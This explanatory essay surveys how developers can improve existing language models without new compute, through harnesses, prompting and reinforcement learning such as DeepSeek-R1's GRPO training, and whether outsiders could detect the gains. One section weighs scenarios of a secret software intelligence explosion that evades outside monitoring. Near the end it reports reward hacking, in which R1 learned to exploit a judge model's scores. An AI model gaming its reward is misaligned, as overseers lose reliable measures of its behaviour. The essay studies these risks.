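# How AI developers can improve existing models quickly without new compute, and how much outsiders would know

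## What it means to improve a model without starting again

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A company that wants a better one can train a new model from scratch, which takes months and a very large number of specialised chips, or it can improve a model it already has, sometimes within days and on chips it already runs. Many proposals for governing AI rely on counting chips and watching for very large training runs. They are much better suited to overseeing the training of new models than the improvement of existing ones. How much that matters depends on how much developers can improve existing models.

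### From random numbers to a working model

A language model is a neural network, which is made up of layers of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. What the model can do depends on these weights. Developers can save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, and resume training from it later.

A network's weights start out random, and its output is gibberish. In pretraining, the developer feeds the network an enormous quantity of text. The network predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one), and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made those predictions better. This phase takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a February 2026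 survey by more than 100 independent experts. The result is the base model, which has picked up grammar, facts and some ability to reason. It only continues text, however, so it may well respond to a question with more questions.

Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the training algorithm makes the behavior that led to high scores more likely. The scores may come from human preferences or from automatic checks, such as whether a program runs or a sum is correct. The developer then combines the model with other software, such as a chat window, web search and filters for harmful content, and runs it for employees or customers.

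Few developers publish how long each phase takes, but the Allen Institute for AI does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed timeline for a model with 32 billion weights. From start to finish, training took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 chips. Pretraining took about 47 of those days, including two short stages that the team counts as part of it, and post-training took about nine. The team spent much of the nine days repeating steps. For example, it ran supervised fine-tuning at four different settings side by side for 36 hours, because the theory of post-training is too weak to predict which setting will work best. *EngGPT2* (2026), which describes another open model, reports an even larger imbalance. Post-training took about 4,000 chip-hours, less than 2% of the roughly 235,000 used for pretraining.

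Neither model is a leading commercial system, and the balance may well differ in those that are. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came mostly from larger models and more pretraining. Developers that get more out of post-training have reason to spend more on it.

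### Compute and effective compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer spends on training a model. The usual rule of thumb, which appears in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), is

$$\text{training compute} \approx 6 \times \text{training tokens} \times \text{number of weights}.$$

The factor of six in the rule comes from roughly two operations per weight to make a prediction and four to work out the correction, for each token. For the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 model, pretrained on about 5.5 trillion tokens, the rule gives about $10^{24}$ operations.

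Two runs with the same training compute can still produce very different models, if one of them uses better methods or better data. Algorithmic progress is the usual name for such improvements. On the definition in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a page where that research organisation follows the trend, they let models reach the same capabilities with less computation. Effective compute puts the two factors together:

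$$\text{effective compute} = \text{efficiency gain} \times \text{training compute}.$$

Suppose a method from the reference year needs $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations to reach some level of skill and a new method needs $10^{24}$, so the efficiency gain is 3. A developer who spends $10^{24}$ operations on the new method has an effective compute of $3 \times 10^{24}$, with no more chips than before.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that better pretraining methods had doubled effective compute every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. The central estimate is equivalent to growth of about 2.7 times a year. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter gives a higher and much less certain estimate of about 10 times a year, including post-training, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. Its author calls the evidence shoddy and expects his guess to change from day to day.

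Both figures mostly describe better ways to train a new model, so neither measures how quickly a developer can improve a model it already has. Some of the measured progress may also have come from growth in compute itself, because certain methods pay off more at larger scale. The newsletter essay cites an experiment comparing the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at $10^{15}$ operations and 26 times as efficient at $3 \times 10^{16}$, and the increase required no new invention. A developer whose training runs stop growing would lose that part of the gain.

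### Three kinds of improvement

For the question of speed, what matters about an improvement is how much work it takes to apply.

Developers can make some improvements without changing the model's weights. For example, adding "think step by step" to a question makes many models better at problems that need several stages of reasoning. Developers can also give the model a web browser or let it write out more reasoning before it answers. They can make these changes in an afternoon, though longer reasoning uses extra chip time whenever someone uses the model.

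Developers can make other improvements by continuing training from a checkpoint. A warm start is a training run that begins from existing weights instead of random ones, and a warm-started improvement is a better method that a developer can add this way without repeating pretraining. After the first Olmo 3 release, for example, Ettinger and colleagues continued their best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days on 224 chips. The base model stayed the same, and the result, Olmo 3.1 Think, replaced the earlier version as their flagship. Another improvement took even less time. Within the original 47 days, after the main pretraining run had ended, the team trained the model for about one more day on long documents. It could then handle up to 65,000 tokens of text at once, while the main run had used stretches of about 8,000.

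The remaining improvements need fresh pretraining. Between Olmo 2 and Olmo 3, the same institute assembled a new collection of about six trillion tokens, including a large new source of academic papers, and changed the network so that three in every four layers attend only to the last 4,096 tokens. To benefit from both changes, it spent 47 days pretraining a new base model. A change can move out of this group if researchers find a way to build the new component into finished weights, which makes it a warm-started improvement.

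Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* reports that some enhancements made after pretraining improved models as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would have, for less than 1% of the training cost. This multiple is called the compute-equivalent gain.

### What "without new compute" means

"Without new compute" means that the developer does not add to its stock of chips by buying or renting more, or by opening a new data centre. Further training still needs chip time, which the developer has to take from something else, such as another experiment, the next pretraining run or service to customers.

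Suppose a pretraining run fills a developer's cluster for 100 days. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* puts current training runs at roughly three months, so 100 days is about right for a leading model. A change that needs 2% as much chip time takes two days on the same cluster, or 20 days on a tenth of it, leaving the rest for other work. In general, a change that needs a fraction $c$ of the chip time of a $T$-day run takes $cT/s$ days on a share $s$ of the cluster.

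Olmo's day of training on long documents used a little over 2% of the chip time of the whole pretraining phase. The 21-day extension of its reinforcement learning used 4,704 chip-days, about 11% of the roughly 43,000 used in pretraining. Spread evenly over all 1,024 chips, the extension would have taken less than five days, but reinforcement learning is hard to spread evenly. The model has to write out its attempts token by token before they can be scored, and chips sit partly idle in the meantime. *EngGPT2* reports that during post-training its chips did well under 10% of the arithmetic they were capable of. The percentages therefore have to refer to chip time, because a percentage of arithmetic operations would make post-training look quicker than it is.

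At two days each, fifty such changes would fit into the time of one pretraining run. That is a generous upper limit, because it assumes that fifty worthwhile changes exist, that each still helps once the others are in place, and that the cluster does nothing else for 100 days. The two days also cover only applying a change that somebody has already found and tested, and the tests use chips too. Olmo's 56 days likewise leave out the team's earlier work developing its recipe on smaller models.

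### The forecasting claim

Put together, these facts suggest a claim about the next few years of AI. It has three steps.

1. Warm-started improvements are cheap and quick, so a developer could accumulate many of them in a short time.
2. They need no new data centre, so they could happen without outsiders seeing them.
3. Public estimates of what the most capable systems can do could then be out of date.

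The idea that changes that need little compute could accumulate fast goes back at least to Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025). They considered what would happen if AI systems took over AI research while the amount of hardware stayed fixed. Better software would make the automated researchers more productive, they would find further improvements sooner, and progress might keep speeding up. Long training runs are an obstacle because if every new generation of systems needs months of pretraining, the cycle can repeat only a few times a year.

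Eth and Davidson listed several ways around this. Developers could rely on prompting, surrounding software and shorter fine-tuning, or make training runs quicker. They could also make progress without retraining, "by modifying parts of already existing systems in novel ways". Eth and Davidson give this last suggestion one sentence, with no example and no estimate of how large the gains might be. They concede a little later that every approach without long training runs might fail or stop producing gains. The later Forethought piece on retraining leaves gains from modifying existing systems out of its models, and says only that they could potentially allow very fast progress. So the first step began as a conjecture, which experiments on existing models can test.

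A new data centre takes a long time to build and is visible from space, but a two-day training run in an existing building gives a satellite nothing new to photograph. *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that most of the construction would come before the rapid progress, and that a data centre serving weak models to the public looks much like one running powerful models for the company's own use. Its author still rates a secret intelligence explosion as "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning". Employees could also give a company away, because they know what it is doing.

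The third step requires some delay between an advance and the public learning of it, and some delay is already normal. Leading models are used inside the company for months before their release, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier*. AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* puts the typical delay between a new capability and its announcement at about three to nine months, which its author calls a guess. Outsiders could not make up for this delay with estimates based on training compute. Eth and Davidson expected rapid software progress to make such measures outdated for the leading developers, and the Epoch AI newsletter essay reports that there is too little public data on post-training compute to work out a reliable trend.

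The faster the hidden model improves during a delay, the more the delay misleads people. Six months of progress at 2 times a year multiplies effective compute by about 1.4, which outsiders could miss without being far wrong. At 10 times a year the factor is 3.2, and at 50 times a year it is about 7. Those rates span the newsletter's range for all software progress, including progress that needs fresh pretraining. The rate for warm-started improvements alone could be much lower, which would make the third step less serious.

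## How much a trained model can gain from better use

Better prompts, tools and longer reasoning can all raise a model's test scores with little or no change to its weights. These gains are hard to compare across tests, because ten points on a maths test is not the same improvement as ten points on a general-knowledge quiz. Compute-equivalent gain measures each one as the extra training compute that would have raised the score as much.

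### How to measure a gain in training compute

The calculation has four steps.

1. Take a model trained with compute $C$ and record its score $p$ on some test.
2. Add the new method and record the new score, $p^*$.
3. Look at how scores rise with training compute among models that lack the method, and read off the compute $C'$ that gives a score of $p^*$.
4. Divide. The compute-equivalent gain is $C'/C$.

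Here is an example with invented numbers. A model trained with $10^{24}$ operations scores 40%, and a model trained with ten times as many scores 60%. A new prompt raises the smaller model's score to 54%. If scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, at 20 points for every factor of ten, the 14-point rise is worth

$$\frac{C'}{C} = 10^{14/20} \approx 5.$$

Without the prompt, the developer would have needed about five times the training compute to reach 54%.

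The compute-equivalent gain depends as much on how fast scores rise with training compute as on the method itself. On a test where ten times more compute adds only 5 points, the same 14-point rise would equal a gain of $10^{14/5}$, or about 630. An enormous gain may just mean that extra training does little for the skill being tested.

### The 2023 study

Tom Davidson, Jean-Stanislas Denain, Pablo Villalobos and Guillem Bas introduced the measure in December 2023, in the Epoch AI study that produced the headline figure of gains equivalent to 5 to 20 times more compute for under 1% of the training cost. They sorted enhancements into five types, and the table gives one of their examples for each.

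| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to call a calculator, a search engine and other tools | over 20 on facts, maths and dates | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Prompting | Chain of thought, which gets the model to reason step by step | over 9 on many tests | none | 10 times |
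| Scaffolding | LATS, a program that has the model explore and rate many possible courses of action | over 10 on programming | none | about 80 times |
| Solution selection | Verification, in which a fine-tuned copy of the model picks the best of 100 answers | over 26 on maths problems | about 0.05% | 200 times |
| Data generation | Fine-tuning on coding puzzles that the model wrote and solved itself | over 22 on programming | about 0.04% | unchanged |

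The team used published results rather than running new experiments. They looked for cases where a small model with an enhancement beat a larger model without it, then divided the larger model's training compute by the smaller one's to estimate the gain. In one case, a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion weights, using a verifier to choose among its answers, beat the version with 175 billion weights, which had taken about 26 times as much compute to train. Because the smaller model won, the true gain from verification on that test should be more than 26-fold.

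Where they found no such pair, they sometimes fitted a line, as in the invented example. One group had improved verification by having people check each step of a solution instead of only the final answer, which added 8 points on a maths test. About 200 times more pretraining compute had added 20 points on the same test, so the gain was $200^{8/20}$, or about 8.

There are good reasons to discount these figures. Researchers who invent a method tend to test it where it works well, and for each test the team usually kept the highest gain they could find. The estimates also depend heavily on which models are compared. The figure of 9 for chain of thought comes from Google's PaLM models, where the method improved the 62-billion-weight model more than increasing its size to 540 billion weights did. But the largest PaLM was trained on too little data for its size, which made it easy to beat. When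 the team repeated the estimate with a family of models that was probably better trained, they got gains of 1.2 to 2 on seven tests. An eighth test gave no usable estimate because the larger model did worse on it than the smaller one. Step-by-step reasoning helps most with maths, and most of these tests involved little of it, so the lower figures may understate the gain.

The team put little confidence in any single estimate and more in the estimates as a whole. Averaging reduces random errors, but it does not remove a bias that most of the estimates share.

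### What the number hides

A compute-equivalent gain is specific to one test. Toolformer's gain was over 20 on factual knowledge, about 7 on question answering, and not significant on translation, even though one of its tools was a translator. Twenty times more training compute would probably have helped with all three. The most extreme case in the Epoch AI study is Minerva, a version of PaLM fine-tuned on carefully cleaned scientific papers. When Minerva also generated many answers and chose the most common one, the fitted gain was about 6 on one maths test and 1,200,000 on another. The study team called some of these estimates implausibly high.

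For some tasks, no figure makes sense. A language model without tools cannot run a program or operate laboratory equipment, however much text it has trained on, so there is no curve of performance against training to compare with.

The small GPT-3 model with a verifier used roughly seven times as much computation per answer as the large model it beat. It needed about 200 times as much as the small model alone, while the large model needs about 29 times as much because it has about 29 times as many weights. A developer might accept the extra computation for a few hard research problems, but not for millions of everyday questions.

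Two enhancements may also fix the same weakness. A calculator and a prompt to check every sum both prevent arithmetic errors, so a model that has one gains less from the other. AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests, is one of the few systems with published results for enhancements added one after another. A version with about a billion weights solved 6.7% of problems before six additions and 12.2% after them. Three of the six lowered the score slightly, and two accounted for nearly all the improvement.

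Lifland, Becker and Campos, in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, a March 2024 write-up for the risk-assessment organisation SaferAI, tried to allow for this overlap. They gave each enhancement an exponent, usually below 1, for how much of its gain would survive alongside similar ones. Putting solved examples in the prompt had a gain of 26 by their estimate, and chain of thought had a gain of 3. They gave chain of thought an exponent of 0.5, which made the combined gain

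$$26 \times 3^{0.5} \approx 45,$$

where simple multiplication would give 78. They discounted gains from different types of enhancement in a similar way.

On these assumptions, the combined gain from all known enhancements grew about tenfold a year. The exponents were guesses, and the result depends heavily on them. Over the range that Lifland and colleagues considered defensible for combining different types of enhancement, growth ran from about 4 to 40 times a year. One of the few direct checks suggested that they had been too pessimistic. On questions that require several facts, LATS had an estimated gain of 400 and an older scaffold called ReAct had a gain of 4. Together they reached about 1,850, slightly more than the product of their separate gains. But newer enhancements often use more computation per answer, so some of the apparent progress came only from the extra computation.

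Lifland and colleagues asked readers not to take the tenfold figure too seriously and recommended experiments that keep the base model fixed. They also expected the base model to limit how much enhancements could help. For example, they thought it would be practically impossible to find enhancements that made GPT-2, a 2019 model, as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming.

### Longer thinking and more elaborate systems

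The examples in the 2023 study predate reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Developers began releasing these models in late 2024. Earlier models gained little from extra thinking time, but reinforcement learning made extra thinking much more useful.

Within limits, spending more computation on each answer can partly make up for a smaller or weaker model. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives two examples. With a technique that uses this extra computation, a Qwen model with only 4 billion weights performed about as well as o3-mini, a larger reasoning model from OpenAI. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

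Goemans and colleagues also expect simple aids to matter less as base models improve, because a good model needs less help, while elaborate systems with many steps and tools could matter more. One of their examples is Big Sleep, a Google system that gives a language model a code browser and a debugger. It was the first system of its kind to find a previously unknown security flaw in software. Cases like this make the idea plausible, but they do not measure how the gains change from one generation of models to the next. Tests of the same model in different software come closer to measuring that change.

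### The same model in different harnesses

Researchers now usually call the software around a model a harness. *MedicalHarness* (2026) defines it as the software that controls what the model sees, how its actions are carried out and when a task ends. A fair comparison changes only the harness and keeps the checkpoint, tasks and time limit the same. Any difference in results beyond chance then comes from how people use the model.

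Some software bug-fixing results fit the idea that simple aids matter less for strong models. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, solved 23.2% of problems in one harness and 38.8% in another. The much stronger Claude Opus 4.5 solved 76.8% in a harness of about 100 lines of code and 77.6% in a far more elaborate one.

But the same Opus model gained much more on SWE-bench Pro, where its scores were lower. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), it solved 45.9% of those tasks in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, the coding harness from the model's developer, Anthropic. The tiny gap in the survey may therefore be due more to the test or the two harnesses than to the model's strength.

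Newer models can still be very sensitive to the harness. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), which tests long tasks in several languages, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 92.3% of first attempts in Claude Code and 69.8% in OpenAI's Codex. But the Chinese model GLM-5.1 scored between 78.1% and 79.0% in all four harnesses. Models don't always do best in their own developer's harness; OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best in one called Hermes. *When Agents Fail* (2026) also found that the ranking of harnesses depended on the model and the benchmark.

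This makes the largest reported differences hard to interpret. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* cites a leaderboard on which a single model's score varied by up to nearly 48 percentage points depending on the harness. A gap that large could mean that one harness was very good or that the model struggled to use the other. A developer gains something new only if a harness improves on the best one that already exists.

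For AI research, the gains among good harnesses look small. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested three leading models on long research and development tasks, running each model in three harnesses. Each model's best score from three attempts varied by at most 0.035 between harnesses, and the models always ranked in the same order. Average scores varied slightly more, by up to 0.055, so the harness mainly affected how reliably a model reached its best work. Better reliability is still useful to a company running thousands of automated experiments, but these gains are much smaller than the multiples in the 2023 study.

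A better harness can also save chip time, even if it doesn't raise scores. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) cites an analysis in which some harnesses used up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as others, though the number of tasks the model solved differed only slightly. By using fewer tokens for the same work, a developer that cannot get more chips can free some of its existing capacity for other uses.

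### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

One recent comparison comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. The score depends on how many actions an AI system needs compared with people. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced it.

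OpenAI suspected that the official harness was limiting its models' performance. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record of a game passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again at every turn.

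In July, OpenAI changed two settings so that Sol kept its private reasoning from one action to the next and old messages were summarised (compaction) instead of deleted. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but the benchmark's organisers soon found a large effect too.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results, published on the same day in September, for OpenAI's next flagship model in two harnesses. The Standard harness is a minimal interface that is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. Astra's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter.

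Those two scores come from different reasoning settings, "max" and "high". With both harnesses on "max", the gap is almost the same. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 98.6% in the Provider Adapter, and the Provider Adapter run cost about $17,000 instead of $26,000. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter. In the Standard harness, the score rose from 17.5% on "low" to 62.7% on "max". The total cost also fell, so thinking longer about each move may have prevented many wasted moves. However, "none" scored 35.2%, twice as much as "low".

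ARC Prize treats only the Standard harness as a like-for-like comparison between companies, because every model gets the same information through the same interface. The Provider Adapter score measures how well a model does with software its developer designed for it, including memory features and hidden reasoning that ARC Prize cannot inspect. ARC Prize now publishes both scores with separate labels. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* shows how easily the two are confused. Many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% on the Provider Adapter with Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, so most of the rise remains in a like-for-like comparison.

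The 37-point gap between Astra's two scores does not mean that OpenAI could now improve its products by as much, because it already uses both settings in ChatGPT and Codex. The Standard score therefore understates what its customers have. Outsiders could still find larger gains. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, and TNW reports that it cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia, which did not retrain the model. But a harness that works this well on puzzle games may help little with other tasks, and *ARC-AGI-3* excludes harnesses designed for a particular kind of task from the official leaderboard.

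Ideas that work more widely tend to become part of the model or the service around it. Chain of thought began as a prompting method that outsiders applied to GPT-3, and developers now train models to reason that way. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that the best general ideas from harness research will be absorbed in the same way. Once a developer has built such an idea into its standard product, further gains have to come from a new idea or from changing the weights.

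## Reinforcement learning on an existing model

The best-documented way to improve a finished model by changing its weights is reinforcement learning on problems that a program can check, such as maths questions with a single correct answer or coding tasks with automatic tests. The developer needs problems, a reliable way to check answers, and enough chip time for the model to make a very large number of attempts, but it doesn't need people to write solutions.

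### One training step

The Chinese company DeepSeek used a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) to build R1, a reasoning model it released in January 2025. One researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* said R1 may have inspired almost all the reinforcement learning done on language models in the following months.

For each question, a training step works like this.

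1. The model writes a group of $G$ answers, with some randomness so that they differ.
2. A program gives each answer a reward, for example 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The algorithm compares each reward with the group's average. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

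*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's long technical paper, gives the advantage of answer $i$ as

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)},$$

where $r_i$ is the answer's reward and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary.

If the model writes four answers and only the first is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The correct answer gets an advantage of $0.75/0.43 \approx 1.7$, and each wrong answer gets $-0.25/0.43 \approx -0.6$. If two of the four were correct, each correct answer would get an advantage of 1 and each wrong answer −1. Training therefore reinforces a correct answer more strongly when correct answers are rare.

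If all four answers are wrong, or all four are correct, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from that question, however many chips the developer used to generate the answers. This kind of reinforcement learning therefore works only on problems that the model sometimes but not always solves, which limits how much it can improve the model.

The size of each weight change also needs a limit. Let $\rho_i$ be the probability of answer $i$ under the new weights, divided by its probability under the weights that produced it. GRPO maximises the group's average of

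$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}.$$

The clip function keeps $\rho_i$ within a set range. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, for example, raising a good answer's probability by more than 20% in one round does not improve the objective any further. The last term penalizes drifting too far from a reference copy of the model, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight.

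An older method, PPO, trains a second network to estimate how well the model is likely to do, and judges each answer against that estimate. GRPO uses the group's average instead, so it doesn't need the second network. The feedback is crude, because every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If a correct answer contains a useless detour, training makes the detour more likely too. Over millions of answers, though, the useful steps should turn up more often in the correct ones.

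### What the training did for DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the *Nature* version of the R1 paper, describes two models built on DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion weights.

DeepSeek trained one of the models, R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning alone. At each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. On the 2024 AIME, a maths competition for high-school students, its average accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

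R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during training, although nobody had shown it how to reason at length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. After 8,200 steps, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to about 65,000 tokens, and accuracy jumped.

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. To build R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model and alternated between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It fine-tuned first on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning and later on about 800,000 examples, roughly 600,000 of which were reasoning problems. An early checkpoint scored 59.0% on AIME, and further training raised the score to 79.8% in the final model.

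The table gives scores in percent for the base and for both models built on it.

| Test | What it measures | V3-Base | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | competition maths | 15.6 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | harder academic questions | 64.4 | 68.9 | 84.0 |
| MMLU | general academic knowledge | 87.1 | 88.8 | 90.8 |
| SimpleQA | obscure facts | 20.1 | 30.3 | 30.1 |
| IF-Eval | following instructions exactly | 58.6 | 46.6 | 83.3 |

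Reinforcement learning alone greatly improved the model's maths, which was close to what DeepSeek had trained it on, but barely improved its general academic knowledge and made it worse at following instructions. Most of R1's advantage over R1-Zero in following instructions came from the first round of fine-tuning, which used only a few thousand examples. The next stage was reinforcement learning focused on reasoning, and nearly all of R1's advantage on the harder academic questions had appeared by the end of it.

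The jump in maths may overstate the gain in ability, because the base model can lose marks simply for not giving its answer in the expected form, which a little training can fix. DeepSeek's ordinary chat model, V3, seems a fairer starting point in this respect, but its score of 39.2% on AIME already includes some of the benefit, because DeepSeek trained it partly on the outputs of an early R1-type model.

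The model may also have seen the 2024 questions in training. DeepSeek filtered its training data to remove passages that matched test questions, but it admits that the filter couldn't catch paraphrases. R1 is less likely to have seen the 2025 AIME problems, and it solved 75% of them, against 22% for V3, so leaked questions can explain only a small part of the gain.

R1 also uses far more computation per answer. On 366 competition problems from 2024, it wrote an average of 8,793 tokens per problem and solved 61.8%, while OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote 711 tokens and solved 24.7%. But extra computation alone doesn't close such a gap. Taking the most common of 64 GPT-4o answers to each 2024 AIME question raised its score only from 9.3% to 13.4%. Training taught R1 to use a long answer well, for example by rechecking a step that looked wrong.

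### What the training cost

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the training of V3 at 2.788 million chip-hours, or $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. Nearly all of that went on pretraining. For R1, *DeepSeek-R1* gives these figures:

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating data for fine-tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
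| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

DeepSeek's added training took about 5% as many chip-hours as training the underlying model. R1-Zero took a little over eight days on 512 chips, and R1 took another three or four. If the work could be split perfectly across the 2,048 chips DeepSeek used for pretraining, all 147,000 chip-hours would fit into three days, whereas pretraining took about 54. Both models were trained on the same type of chip, which makes the comparison more direct than most.

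DeepSeek's figures cover only the successful runs. The V3 total leaves out earlier research and experiments, and the R1 total leaves out trials that DeepSeek ran on a smaller model with older chips. Testing also takes a lot of compute. Ettinger and colleagues found that evaluating checkpoints took up a larger share of the chips during Olmo 3's post-training than during pretraining, because reasoning models write long answers to test questions. A developer that had to discover the recipe would have needed a good deal more than 5%.

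Reinforcement learning for MiniMax-M1, another Chinese reasoning model, cost more, at about $530,000, but still took only three weeks on 512 chips, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026).

Smaller models can also gain a lot from later training. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* gives the example of OLMoE, an open model from the institute behind Olmo. Its average score on the team's post-training tests rose from 35 to 48 between the first and second versions. The team left most of the pretraining unchanged, but the newsletter counts the final stretch of pretraining, on especially good data, as part of post-training. The gain also includes the effects of fine-tuning and training on people's preferences, so it doesn't measure reinforcement learning alone.

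Leading American companies have described similar gains without publishing the costs. Interconnects quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that most of the improvements in Claude 3.6 and 3.7 came in post-training.

### Why the cheap phase may end

R1's training took little compute partly because developers had used so little for this kind of training before. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that until recently, most language models used about 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to make tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. At that ratio, tripling post-training compute adds only about 2% to the total.

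Epoch AI uses this to explain why OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, even though it did better on many useful tasks. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new techniques let a developer cut pretraining about tenfold and keep the same performance. In its illustration, a model with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of old-style post-training performs about as well as one with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new kind of post-training. The estimate is based on limited data and varies from test to test.

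OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks that would have taken too much time and too many chips. A larger model needs more computation for every practice attempt, and developers have to run many experiments before the training works well. OpenAI also faced strong competition and had a limited supply of good training problems, so it pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model.

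The comparison covers only final training runs. Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5 probably took more total compute, including experiments, than developing GPT-4.5. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

Post-training gets less cheap as it grows. If it costs a fraction $s$ of pretraining, tripling it multiplies the total training budget by

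$$\frac{1 + 3s}{1 + s}.$$

| Post-training cost relative to pretraining | Rise in total budget if post-training triples |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 100% | 100% |
| 1,000% | 182% |

In the last row, the whole budget comes close to tripling, which is where Epoch AI warned developers were heading. Epoch AI cites an estimate that companies could expand this type of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that started at 1% of pretraining would match it in eight months. In September 2025, Epoch AI wrote that this growth probably couldn't last much more than a year.

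DeepSeek put the reinforcement-learning budget for V3.2, a later model that also has a new attention mechanism, at more than 10% of the pretraining cost, about twice R1's share. That share is no longer negligible, but it is still small enough for a large increase to be affordable.

A developer that can't add chips needs more time for any extra training. R1's training would have taken three days on DeepSeek's full cluster. If each further gain of the same size required three times as much training, the next three runs would take 9, 27 and 81 days, and the last would be longer than V3's pretraining. The tripling is an assumption, and a more efficient training method would shorten every run, but a developer can't count on large gains from reinforcement learning every few days just because the first took three.

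Besides chips, the developer needs problems of the right difficulty and a checker that the model can't fool. When DeepSeek used a second model to judge helpfulness, the judge's scores kept rising while performance on programming contests fell. The model had learned to exploit the judge's scoring, which researchers call reward hacking. DeepSeek therefore limited preference-based rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final round of reinforcement learning.

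Realistic software engineering was harder to train for than contest problems. R1 solved 49.2% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a test based on real bugs, compared with 42.0% for V3. DeepSeek blamed the small gain on a lack of suitable training data. Epoch AI names the work of building more practice tasks as one of the limits on how fast companies can scale up.

### Does the training add new abilities?

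Reinforcement learning may only make a model more reliable at things it could already do. If so, the base model's abilities limit how much the training can improve it.

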